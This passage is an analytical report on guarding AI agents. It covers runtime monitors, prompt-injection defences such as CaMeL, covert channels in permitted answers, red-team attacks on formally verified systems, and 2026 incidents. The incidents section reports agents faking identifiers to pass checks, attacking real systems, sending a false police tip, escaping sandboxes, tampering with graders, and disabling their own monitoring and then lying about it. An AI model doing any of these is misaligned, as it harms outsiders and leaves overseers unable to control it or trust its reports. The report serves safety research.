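The plan does help in one case that blocking can't handle, when a rule requires an action, such as reading a file back after writing it to confirm the result. A monitor can refuse a forbidden call but can't make an agent carry out a required one. Soteria checks in advance that the plan includes the required action and checks at the end that the agent has done it. A hostile agent could still stop halfway, so designers should avoid rules that leave the system unsafe until the agent takes a further step.

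### The verifier tax

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't necessarily help agents complete tasks safely. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) tested guards on an earlier version of the airline and retail tasks with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The guards intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. The guards also lengthened conversations and used more computing power, which Sah and Sah call the verifier tax.

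Agents that completed tasks often did so unsafely, mainly because they got past a required identity check with made-up customer identifiers. Nobody had told them to attack the guard. A specification needs to cover where a value came from as well as what it looks like, and Soteria's rules can do this. One requires a refund amount to come from a real reservation record, so a plausible but invented number won't pass.

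Results from He and colleagues suggest that a guard's effect on performance depends on its design. With Opus, an unguarded agent completed 47% of the retail tasks without a violation. The two rule-based monitors lowered this to 38% and 30%, because blocked agents often failed to recover. Soteria raised it to 90%. Its verified plan probably helped, but its ready-made procedures, which the other agents lacked, may have helped too. He and colleagues tested the components separately only on airline tasks and with two cheaper models, so the reason for Opus's large gain is still unclear.

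In *VerAct*, Nguyen also found that a separate symbolic checker works better than asking a language model to verify its own actions. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, VerAct's agents broke no constraints and succeeded 80.1% of the time, compared with 15.4% for guardrails that relied on generated code. Self-checking made performance 41% worse, mostly because models confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. Nguyen's example constraints include medication limits and financial thresholds, which are much easier to write as formulas than a ban on deception.

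The wider evidence is thin. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for such agents. Runtime monitoring was the most mature enforcement method, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. In one study of household agents, it cut unsafe actions by 65%, a useful improvement but far from a guarantee. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, and each of those claims rested on one or two studies in narrow domains. *Soteria* appeared after their database search ended in May 2026. It verifies whole plans, but it is also a single study.

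### Treating a model's output as untrusted data

An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions hidden by an attacker, which is called prompt injection. CaMeL, a case study in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), deals with this by separating the model that plans from the model that reads. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the outside material but can't call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

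If an attacker's text changes the address on an outgoing message, CaMeL's interpreter can detect that the address came from an untrusted source and block private data from going there. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, CaMeL stopped nearly all of them, and the agents performed their tasks about as well as they did without it.

This comes closer to a real adversary than the experiments with trains and bookings, because the attacks are deliberate. But the attacks come through the data, and CaMeL trusts the privileged model to write an honest plan. A control evaluation would treat that model as untrusted too. The interpreter's policies would then be the only protection, and they would have to block every harmful plan, not just harmful changes to a good one.

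*SPA* (2026) makes plans easier to check by limiting what a planner can write. Its plans consist of a few kinds of step, such as reading, branching and acting, with labels that show which data are confidential and which are trustworthy. Planners can't put arbitrary computations into conditions or tool arguments, so before anything runs, a checker can decide whether information would flow somewhere it shouldn't. As with coarse models of the tank, making proofs easier reduces flexibility, because the agent can do only what the plan language can express.

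### Answers that leave the AI no choice

A guard may stop every forbidden action and still let an AI hide a message in the permitted ones. Ammann's remedy is to require a proof that the answer is both correct and unique. This would limit the AI to one bit per question, since it could only choose whether to answer or decline.

More generally, if a task has *N* acceptable answers, the AI's choice to give one of them or none can carry up to log₂(*N* + 1) bits. With one acceptable answer, this is one bit. If the task is to put six meetings into six slots in any order, there are 720 acceptable answers and the choice can carry about 9.5 bits. A short report with 30 places where either of two words would do has more than a billion versions and can carry 30 bits.

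The limit also depends on how the guard handles the answer. The guard should discard the proof after checking it, because a proof can usually take many forms and the choice of form could carry information. It should also release the answer at a fixed time, so that a delay can't carry information. Even at one bit per question, 1,000 questions allow up to 1,000 bits.

Parts of the tasks in this section have unique answers, but none of the complete tasks does, which gives a rough idea of how often real work has them. A refund has one correct amount if the policy determines it. Cancelling a reservation has one correct result in the airline's database, but the agent can look things up in different orders and word its messages in different ways. A train can choose from a range of safe accelerations. Mehmood and colleagues point out that several safe command sequences can exist from the same state,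 and two good versions of a document will almost never match word for word.

A designer can sometimes make an answer unique by changing the question. Suppose a grid operator wants the cheapest way to divide demand between power stations that are already running, and each station's cost per extra unit rises with its output. This problem has exactly one best solution, and a fixed rounding rule determines its last digits. If the operator must also decide which stations to switch on, two identical stations are enough to create a tie.

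A tie-breaking rule can fix that, for instance by requiring whichever of the best solutions comes first alphabetically. The AI must then prove that no equally good solution comes earlier, which may be far harder than proving that its solution works. Where this is too hard, the guard can instead limit how much information the AI's choice can carry. A limit of 9.5 bits might be acceptable for the meeting planner, but for a long document, any limit low enough to be useful would keep the AI from writing well.

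Requiring a unique answer is therefore practical for calculations, yes-or-no questions about formal systems and some optimisation problems. These could be valuable parts of larger jobs, with people or trusted software doing the rest, but probably only a small share of whole jobs fit this requirement. Even a unique answer can do harm if the question is wrong. For example, if the person who wrote the problem forgot a safety limit, the cheapest plan for a power grid can be dangerous even though the AI's proof is valid.

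### Specifications and models written by AI

Most of these guards enforce rules that people wrote or corrected by hand, which is slow. The obvious shortcut is to have a language model produce the rules. Dantas and colleagues regard this step as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from English into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Models do much better on textbook puzzles such as stacking blocks, but those puzzles have a small, fixed set of objects and actions.

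A bad translation can make a guard too strict or leave out the danger. Suppose a cleaning robot must not enter a laboratory while an experiment is running. If the model writes that the robot must never enter, the robot is safe but can't clean the room. If the model leaves out the rule, a planner can prove that walking in during an experiment satisfies the specification.

SafePlanBench was meant to test this approach systematically. Its creator, Agustín Martinez Suñé, had language models translate instructions into PDDL so that a conventional planner could enforce the safety constraints. According to Manifund's *Seeking funding to develop and evaluate a new benchmark*, preliminary experiments suggested that the planner kept agents safe even under adversarial attacks. Martinez Suñé built a generator for problems in which a robot moves objects between rooms, with adjustable numbers of objects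 and constraints, and planned to study which kinds of constraint models break most often. Around the middle of 2026, a project funded by ARIA absorbed the work, and SafePlanBench in its original form stopped being the main focus. The early results are encouraging, but they can't settle how well the method works on a broad range of tasks. (SafePlan-Bench, which Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) built from 2,027 everyday tasks, is a different benchmark.)

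Human checking helps, but people also miss errors. He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause and produced between 24 and 41 formulas per benchmark in only a few hours. When they audited the results, they still had to correct some rules and add missing ones. Those were honest mistakes in small rulebooks, whereas a hostile AI would leave out a rule whose absence auditors were unlikely to notice. Researchers could measure this risk by planting omissions in a specification and counting how many the auditors find, much like Kaur's positive controls.

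More varied settings will need larger specifications. *Guardian Angels in the Wild* covers 200 scenarios in which agents plan people's days and send commands to devices such as self-driving cars and insulin pumps. In these scenarios, a plan can look sensible but be dangerous because constraints from different parts of life interact. Separate rules for the car and the pump could each be correct and still allow a journey that delays a meal after an insulin dose.

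Delgrange proposes that language models write the environment model as well, arguing that existing shields tend to need an accurate model from the start or work only in small domains. In the proposed loop, a language model writes a program that describes an unfamiliar environment, a verifier checks the program against the specification, and the language model revises it. The agent then acts and collects new data. These data are needed to find anything the program has left out, because the verifier can only find contradictions between the program and the specification.

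Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification. The easiest program to verify is one in which nothing dangerous can happen, so training would also need to reward predicting real events, including rare and harmful ones.

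## What happened when verified systems were attacked

Few of the AI agents in the guard experiments were trying to get past their guards. Formally verified software has faced tougher opponents, because professional red teams and academic researchers have spent years looking for flaws in it. Most of it is non-AI software that flies drones, compiles programs or connects laptops to Wi-Fi. But its proofs have the same parts as a GS AI guarantee, including a specification, a model of the surroundings and a trusted computing base, so the attacks are good evidence about which part is likely to fail first.

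### A drone and a helicopter

Between 2012 and 2017, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, in which it used formal methods to rebuild the software of several vehicles and paid professional hackers to attack the results. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by three of the programme's managers, explains that the attackers knew everything about each vehicle, including its source code, but couldn't physically touch it. To limit the programme's scope, everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

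The red team first attacked the original vehicles to provide a baseline. It had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. In one demonstration, it took control of a small quadcopter in flight and shut out the real operator.

Over the next 16 months, engineers rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They wrote much of it in a new language that rules out memory errors, the programming mistakes behind many break-ins. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthenticated sender, and that its motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. An enemy could still keep messages from reaching it by jamming the radio. The red team was given another six weeks and full access to the source code, and failed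 to break in.

The second phase came closer to a control evaluation, because Fisher and colleagues in effect assumed that part of the vehicle was already hostile. The engineers added a computer running seL4, a verified microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls what every other program is allowed to do. seL4 divided the computer into two partitions, one for the verified code and one for Linux and an unverified camera application. The red team then got administrator access to the Linux partition, so it could run any code it liked there.

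After six weeks, the red team had not escaped from the partition or disrupted the vehicle. In one test, the team attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera application, but did not affect anything the quadcopter needed to fly. The engineers also installed the new software on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

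This arrangement resembles the joint claim, in which a proof covers every policy that an AI behind a guard could follow. The seL4 proof assumes that user programs can do anything the processor allows, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. It would also cover a hostile AI in the Linux partition. However, isolation only stops a program from tampering with others. If the flight software had relied on the camera to avoid obstacles, a hostile program could have caused a crash by falsely reporting a clear path, without leaving its partition.

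In the third phase, the engineers added a verified geofence, a guard that overrides other commands to keep a vehicle inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues report that the helicopter stayed in its zone even when a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malware or a camera arrived with malware already installed.

The red team's own account is less flattering. In Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), its final report, the red team credited the engineers with unprecedented security against many important classes of attack, but it also found vulnerabilities that remained at the end of the programme. It sorted them into three groups:

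- **Specifications that didn't match what the designers wanted.** The red team found a way to violate the geofence on one of the aircraft. It could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the designers had a poor model of how well the vehicle could slow down.
- **Communications.** The programme had decided early on that many aspects of communications security were out of scope, and the finished vehicles had weaknesses there.
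- **Misuse of the tools.** People who weren't experts in formal methods sometimes believed that a tool guaranteed more than it did.

Draper Laboratory counts the ground vehicle's crashes as a specification problem, but the crashes also involve an error in the environment model. The shield for a train would fail in the same way if its engineers had overestimated how well the brakes work. None of the three groups consists of proved statements that turned out to be false.

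The two accounts can both be true, because the managers' most striking results concern remote break-ins and escapes from a partition, while many of the remaining weaknesses lay outside what the engineers had proved. But a reader who saw only the managers' paper could easily think that the red team had found nothing left to attack.

The red team used formal methods too. It built tools that turned source code into mathematical models, then searched those models automatically for bad behaviour. In one case the search found a replay attack, which reuses an old message. Human testers had already discovered this attack and the researchers knew what they were looking for, so the result is only modest evidence that such tools can find new attacks.

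In 2021, DARPA invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention to attack the HACMS software. According to Air Force Magazine, nobody succeeded. This is weaker evidence than the earlier tests, in which professionals worked for six weeks with the source code, because the skill of the DEF CON attackers is unknown.

### What the seL4 proof cost

Some accounts put the effort of verifying seL4 at about 20 person-years, while ARIA's 2026 call for proposals puts it at about 27. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains the difference with the seL4 team's own breakdown of the effort, which follows.

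| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the code meets its specification | 20.5 |
| Verifying a faster way of passing messages | 0.4 |
| Proving security properties, such as isolation between partitions | 4.1 |
| Checking that the compiled program matches the source code | 2.0 |
| Modelling how to configure a system, with a proof | 2.0 |

The correctness proof alone, which established that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, took about 20 person-years. Adding the message-passing, security and compilation work brings the total to exactly 27, which is probably where the higher figure comes from. The right number depends on what someone wants to guarantee. The HACMS engineers, for example, also relied on isolation between partitions, which took further proofs.

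Other figures cover different work. Fisher and colleagues give 13 person-years for writing the kernel and proving it correct, and separately count another nine for general proof tools. *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the group that maintains seL4, gives about 25 person-years for all the work up to the first complete proof in 2009. Klein and colleagues give 22.7 for the same work.

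Because the tools now existed, Klein and colleagues expected building a similar kernel to take only eight person-years, six of them for the proof. But one new feature that affected less than 5% of the code still took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that the proof used throughout the kernel.

Verification also uncovered 144 defects in the kernel's C code, on top of the 16 that testing and student projects had found before verification began in earnest. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but they could often crash the kernel or create a security hole.

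The security proofs uncovered ways for information to pass between partitions, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Most of these weren't coding errors. The team dealt with them largely by adding conditions on how to configure the system, so a customer who ignores those conditions doesn't get the guarantee.

Klein and colleagues also compared calculated and measured worst cases for the time seL4 takes to respond to an interrupt, a signal that a device needs attention. Their analysis gave an upper limit of 481 microseconds, but the longest delay they measured was 95. If the analysis is sound, the true worst case lies between the two. The measurements may have missed a slower case, much as a red team may miss a stronger attack, and the analysis used worst-case assumptions wherever the processor's behaviour was uncertain. The fivefold gap is a rare numerical example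 of how loose a sound overapproximation can be.

The proofs still have a trusted computing base. Klein and colleagues assume that the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code, the cache management and the hardware are correct. They no longer have to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions, because they checked its output. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, that result now covers two processor families, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. On other processors, users may still have to trust the compiler.

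### Where verified systems failed

seL4 held up well in the HACMS tests, but researchers have found flaws in or around other verified systems. Each flaw can be traced to an assumption that turned out to be false.

A distributed system is a group of computers that work together over a network, such as the servers behind a large database. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or make them return wrong answers.

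Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. For instance, a proof may assume that a file is either complete or absent, but a computer can crash halfway through writing it. Three bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the verified protocols themselves.

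They then wrote a toolkit to test the interfaces between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. This is a good model for dividing the work between proofs and tests. The proof already covered more cases inside the protocol than any tester could try, so the testers could concentrate on the proof's assumptions.

**CompCert** is a compiler for the C programming language with a proof that the instructions it produces do the same thing as the original program. John Regehr and colleagues tested it and many other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert.

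Fisher and colleagues explain that some of CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which reads the source code and which nobody had yet verified, and the rest were in the mathematical description of the hardware. The front end was part of the trusted computing base, while the hardware description was part of the environment model, since a processor is part of a compiler's surroundings. CompCert's developers later fixed and verified the front end.

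Regehr's team found no bugs in the verified middle of the CompCert compiler after about six years of processor time spent on random tests. The same tests found bugs in the middle of every other compiler tested, none of which was verified. Random testing can't establish that a compiler is correct, but this difference is strong evidence that the proof removed real bugs.

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, the two sides exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), by a Stanford team, proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity.

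Twelve years later, Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that an attacker could still undermine the encryption through a flaw they called KRACK. The encryption was secure only if a device never reset certain counters while using the same key, but an attacker could make a device reinstall the key it was already using, which reset the counters. The mathematical model of the handshake didn't include key installation, so the proof didn't cover how often a device installed a key.

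Both proved statements remained true, because the attack did not reveal the key or let anyone impersonate the network in the handshake. The main failure was therefore in the specification. Users wanted their messages kept private, but the proof was about keeping the key secret. To prove that messages stayed private, the researchers would have had to model what devices did with the key after agreeing on it.

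**Rowhammer.** Nearly every software proof assumes that memory keeps whatever a program last stored there. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, found that this was false for many ordinary memory chips, because heavy use of one row of memory cells could change the contents of neighbouring rows. The effect, known as Rowhammer, appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In 2015, researchers at Google used it to gain full control of a Linux computer.

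A correct program can therefore still go wrong on faulty hardware. Data can change between two steps without any instruction to change it, and the seL4 proofs do not rule this out because they assume correct hardware. As with the jammed outlet in the tank example, records of accidental faults are a poor guide to how often a hostile program could cause them.

The table sorts these flaws, together with two from the HACMS vehicles, by what failed.

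| What failed | Examples |
|---|---|
| The proof or the tools that check it | 2 of the 16 distributed-system bugs |
| The specification | 3 of the distributed-system bugs; the drone programme's geofence; the Wi-Fi handshake |
| The environment model | The ground vehicle's braking; CompCert's description of the hardware |
| The trusted computing base | 11 of the distributed-system bugs; CompCert's unverified front end; memory affected by Rowhammer |

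Some of these examples could be classified differently. The missing step in the Wi-Fi proof could also count as an error in the model, and a bug in connecting code often reflects a false belief about the operating system. Still, no example in the table is a reasoning error in a machine-checked proof. The closest are the two bugs in verification tools, which could make a tool wrongly report success.

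These cases aren't a random sample. Researchers who know that a program's core has a proof will naturally look for flaws around it, and nobody has counted the verified systems that have escaped serious attack because few people use them. But a hostile AI would have the same reason to look outside the proof. For GS AI, this suggests that auditors should spend most of their time on specifications, models and connecting code, and much less on rereading proofs that a computer has already checked.

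### ARIA changes course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards the kind of work HACMS did. It had planned to fund a team to develop AI systems that could use its verification tools, but it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that AI companies' models were improving faster than expected, so many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that the programme would select no one.

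ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Ammann, the programme's new director, described the change in the second version of the programme's thesis in May 2026.

The thesis also no longer relies on the original plan, which was to demonstrate guards so convincingly that people would agree to deploy powerful AI only behind them. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme concentrates instead on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

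This changes the purpose substantially. The first plan was to put guards around powerful AI, whereas the new one is mainly to protect other systems from attackers who may be using it. The two aims overlap because a guard is itself software that a hostile AI could attack. But securing a power station does not limit what an AI can do elsewhere, so progress on the new plan would not by itself achieve the old one's aim.

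Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for critical infrastructure. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control are exposed to attack because connections that once had dedicated wires now run over the internet. Dalrymple cited HACMS as evidence that verification could help. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for teams to build verified security software and for a separate team to attack it. The call for proposals planned for three to six "blue teams", with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one red team with about £2 million to £3 million. No organisation could serve as both. Each eight-week cycle has three stages:

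1. For six weeks, the blue teams build software and prove that it meets a stated specification under a stated threat model.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break each system and records how it did so.
3. In the last week, the blue teams study the results and choose their next target with ARIA.

One reason ARIA's call gives for wanting both kinds of team is that a proof rules out bugs only as the specification defines them, and "the specification itself may be incomplete". The threat model may also omit real attacks, and the trusted computing base may include assumptions that fail in use. Most of the earlier verified systems failed in these same ways.

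The red team will have one week to attack every blue team's system, whereas the HACMS red team had six weeks for each assessment. It can watch the blue teams while they build and verify, and it can use AI, so it shouldn't have to start from nothing. But if it finds no flaws in that week, the result will be hard to interpret unless ARIA also measures how often the red team finds flaws that are known to be there.

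The call set 1 September 2026 as the starting date, which would put the first week of attacks in the middle of October. Projects can run until the end of November 2027, long enough for about eight cycles. Repetition helps because teams can revise the specification for the next cycle when they find a flaw. It also makes the later results less independent, since the red team and the blue teams will learn each other's habits.

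ARIA makes the bold claim that this work could give defenders a lasting advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to software running on hardware. It argues that if engineers can specify everything the software is allowed to do, and prove that it never does anything else, attackers will have no vulnerabilities left to find.

The argument is valid, but its first condition is very hard to meet. The Wi-Fi handshake was a short, public protocol that experts had studied closely, and their model still left out an important step. ARIA acknowledges that attackers can exploit every layer below the verified one, and it wants proofs to extend down through compiled programs to the hardware. It also notes that many processors don't have formal descriptions yet. Their makers describe them in hundreds of pages of prose, which can be ambiguous.

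ARIA's definition of pure cyber also excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers' products or use physical side channels, which leak information through effects such as a device's power use. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would leave 60% to 70% of the losses. Verification may still reduce some of the rest. The HACMS helicopter stayed in its zone despite a camera that arrived with malware, because the proof of isolation didn't depend on where the hostile code came from.

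### Cheaper proofs

AI is making proofs easier to write. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models had to write programs to meet 12,504 formal specifications and prove that the programs were correct. Models with no special training for the task succeeded on 82% of the problems in the Dafny verification language, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a small program can check the proofs.

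Proofs that take less work to write still depend on assumptions. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so a model could succeed even if a specification left out something that users cared about. The work on seL4 suggests that AI could save the most effort on the proofs themselves. Klein and colleagues spent about four person-months writing the kernel's main specification and 11 person-years proving that the code met it. Attempting the proof also led to about 300 changes to that specification, many of them to fix mistakes. But attempting a proof can only reveal mismatches between the code and the specification, not a danger that the specification omits, such as the reused key in the Wi-Fi handshake.

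Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will write fewer proof steps and concentrate their judgement on specifications and assumptions. Ammann also expects that there will be many more of these, and that people will need to examine them more carefully. ARIA is funding tools to help, including some that show auditors unusual cases and hidden assumptions. AI is also helping attackers find flaws. ARIA notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

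## What incidents with AI agents show

People found most of the flaws in verified systems by deliberately looking for them, but in 2026 AI agents exposed mistaken assumptions that nobody had set out to test. During evaluations and company work, agents broke into real systems, tried to deceive a software developer and sent a false tip to the police. These incidents did not test control evaluations or GS AI. However, every set-up relied on assumptions about what the AI would do and what it could reach, and it is often possible to tell which assumption was wrong.

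### Hacking exercises on the real internet

Developers test an AI's hacking skills with exercises in which it must find a hidden piece of data, the "flag", on a simulated network. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four such exercises that had gone wrong, all built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner.

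Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model decided it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Its stopping may have been luck, since the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran the exercise from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

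Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

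In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no harm from the attempt. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separated it from AISI's other systems. The mistaken belief was about how the AI would behave. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

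### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less dramatic incidents. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data without the required permission or payment, and worked around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

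Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false homicide tip through a police department's online form. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reported that the site belonged to the Philadelphia police and that the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

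Anthropic judges that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. That seems right about the damage, but the tip would have been hard for either approach to catch, because both protect only against harms that somebody has listed. The AI used a public form for its ordinary purpose, so a guard that checked only for break-ins would have let the tip through. A red team playing a hostile AI would probably have been attempting something worse than a false witness statement.

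Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reported. This protects outsiders while the tests run, but it makes the tests less like ordinary use, in which agents routinely browse live websites.

### OpenAI's cases

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In July, agents also breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments, starting with an alert on 27 June.

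OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes a case in which agents escaped from the computer meant to confine them. On the same day, other agents stole OpenAI credentials and tampered with the company's cloud systems. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) explains that the activity targeted the automated systems that graded the models' performance, but did not change the records those systems reviewed. OpenAI had expected the test computer to hold the agents and the agents to try to earn their grades.

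In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The portal's security did not stop the agent from entering an outside system it should have left alone.

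Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are the most worrying for anyone who relies on safeguards. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. A control evaluation or a proof about a guard is worth little if the AI can change the safeguard. OpenAI could have discovered this weakness with a red team given the agents' permissions and told to switch off the monitoring.

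### Driverless cars in a closed road

Waymo's cars are a useful comparison because their failures can be studied without asking whether the cars are hostile. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

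Fortune reported the suspension alongside the company's overall record in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That record is compatible with the suspension, because freeway closures are too rare to have much effect on the average. Several cars also made the same mistake, much as one flaw in an AI model can affect every copy.

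This was the same kind of failure as an off-model event, though not strictly one, because Waymo has not published a GS AI proof for its cars. The remedy is also the same, to include closures in the model and have a safe fallback. Assuming the car was hostile would have added little.

### Which beliefs failed

The people involved left most of their assumptions unstated, so the table infers them from what happened.

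| Incident | Belief about the AI | Belief about its surroundings | Which failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking exercises | It would attack only the exercise | The exercise had no internet connection | Both |
| AISI's hacking exercise | It would use the internet only to get tools | The internet was open | The first |
| The police tip | It would not submit sensitive forms | Live websites were within reach | The first |
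| The escape at OpenAI | It would stay in its test environment | The computer could confine it | Both |
| The Medicare portal | It would leave outside systems alone | The portal would keep intruders out | Both |
| OpenAI's monitoring | It would not touch the monitoring | The monitoring would keep working | Both |
| Waymo's freeway closure | It would drive well in familiar conditions | Conditions would stay familiar | The second |

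The belief about the AI was wrong in every case that involved a language model. This supports the worst-case assumption, but less strongly than the table suggests. If a test is connected to the internet by mistake and the AI sticks to its exercise, nobody reports an incident. The table therefore can't show how often agents behave well when a boundary fails.

### The boundary of the test

A faulty boundary undermines both approaches. In a control evaluation, the evaluators might watch a simulated network and record no harm while the AI attacks a real company. In GS AI, a guard works only if every action passes through it, and a forgotten internet connection lets the AI bypass it. If the environment model assumes no such connection exists but one does, the off-model event has already happened before the AI acts. The first term of the joint bound is then 1, so the bound no longer limits anything.

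Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that a review of recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox. The review did find that models had made use of misconfigurations in several sandboxes, though none of these led to an external compromise. Similarly, in the verified distributed systems, the verified protocols held up and most of the bugs were in the code around them. Isolation is also much easier to specify than harmlessness, and the seL4 team has already proved a version of it.

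Better isolation would have prevented only some of these incidents. AISI's agents used a connection that AISI had given them, the false tip went through an ordinary web form, and OpenAI's monitoring cases involved changes that agents could make inside the company. Many useful jobs require access to real systems, so the boundary has to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones as well as one network from another. Defining acceptable actions involves all the difficulties of writing a specification.

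The testers had also trusted the AI more than their own methods recommend. AISI accepts that it judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. It now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. In a later account of the incident, AISI (2026) goes further and applies the worst-case assumption to the test itself, holding that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

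### Persistence or hostility

Most of the agents seem to have been trying too hard to finish their tasks. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and no attempts to evade oversight. AISI also thinks its agents were pursuing the task, and a mistake in some of the prompts had made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed for the intended solution. OpenAI suggested that its monitoring cases might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

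Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long, open-ended work after it behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The model's persistence let it work for long periods but also gave it more chances to do things users hadn't asked for.

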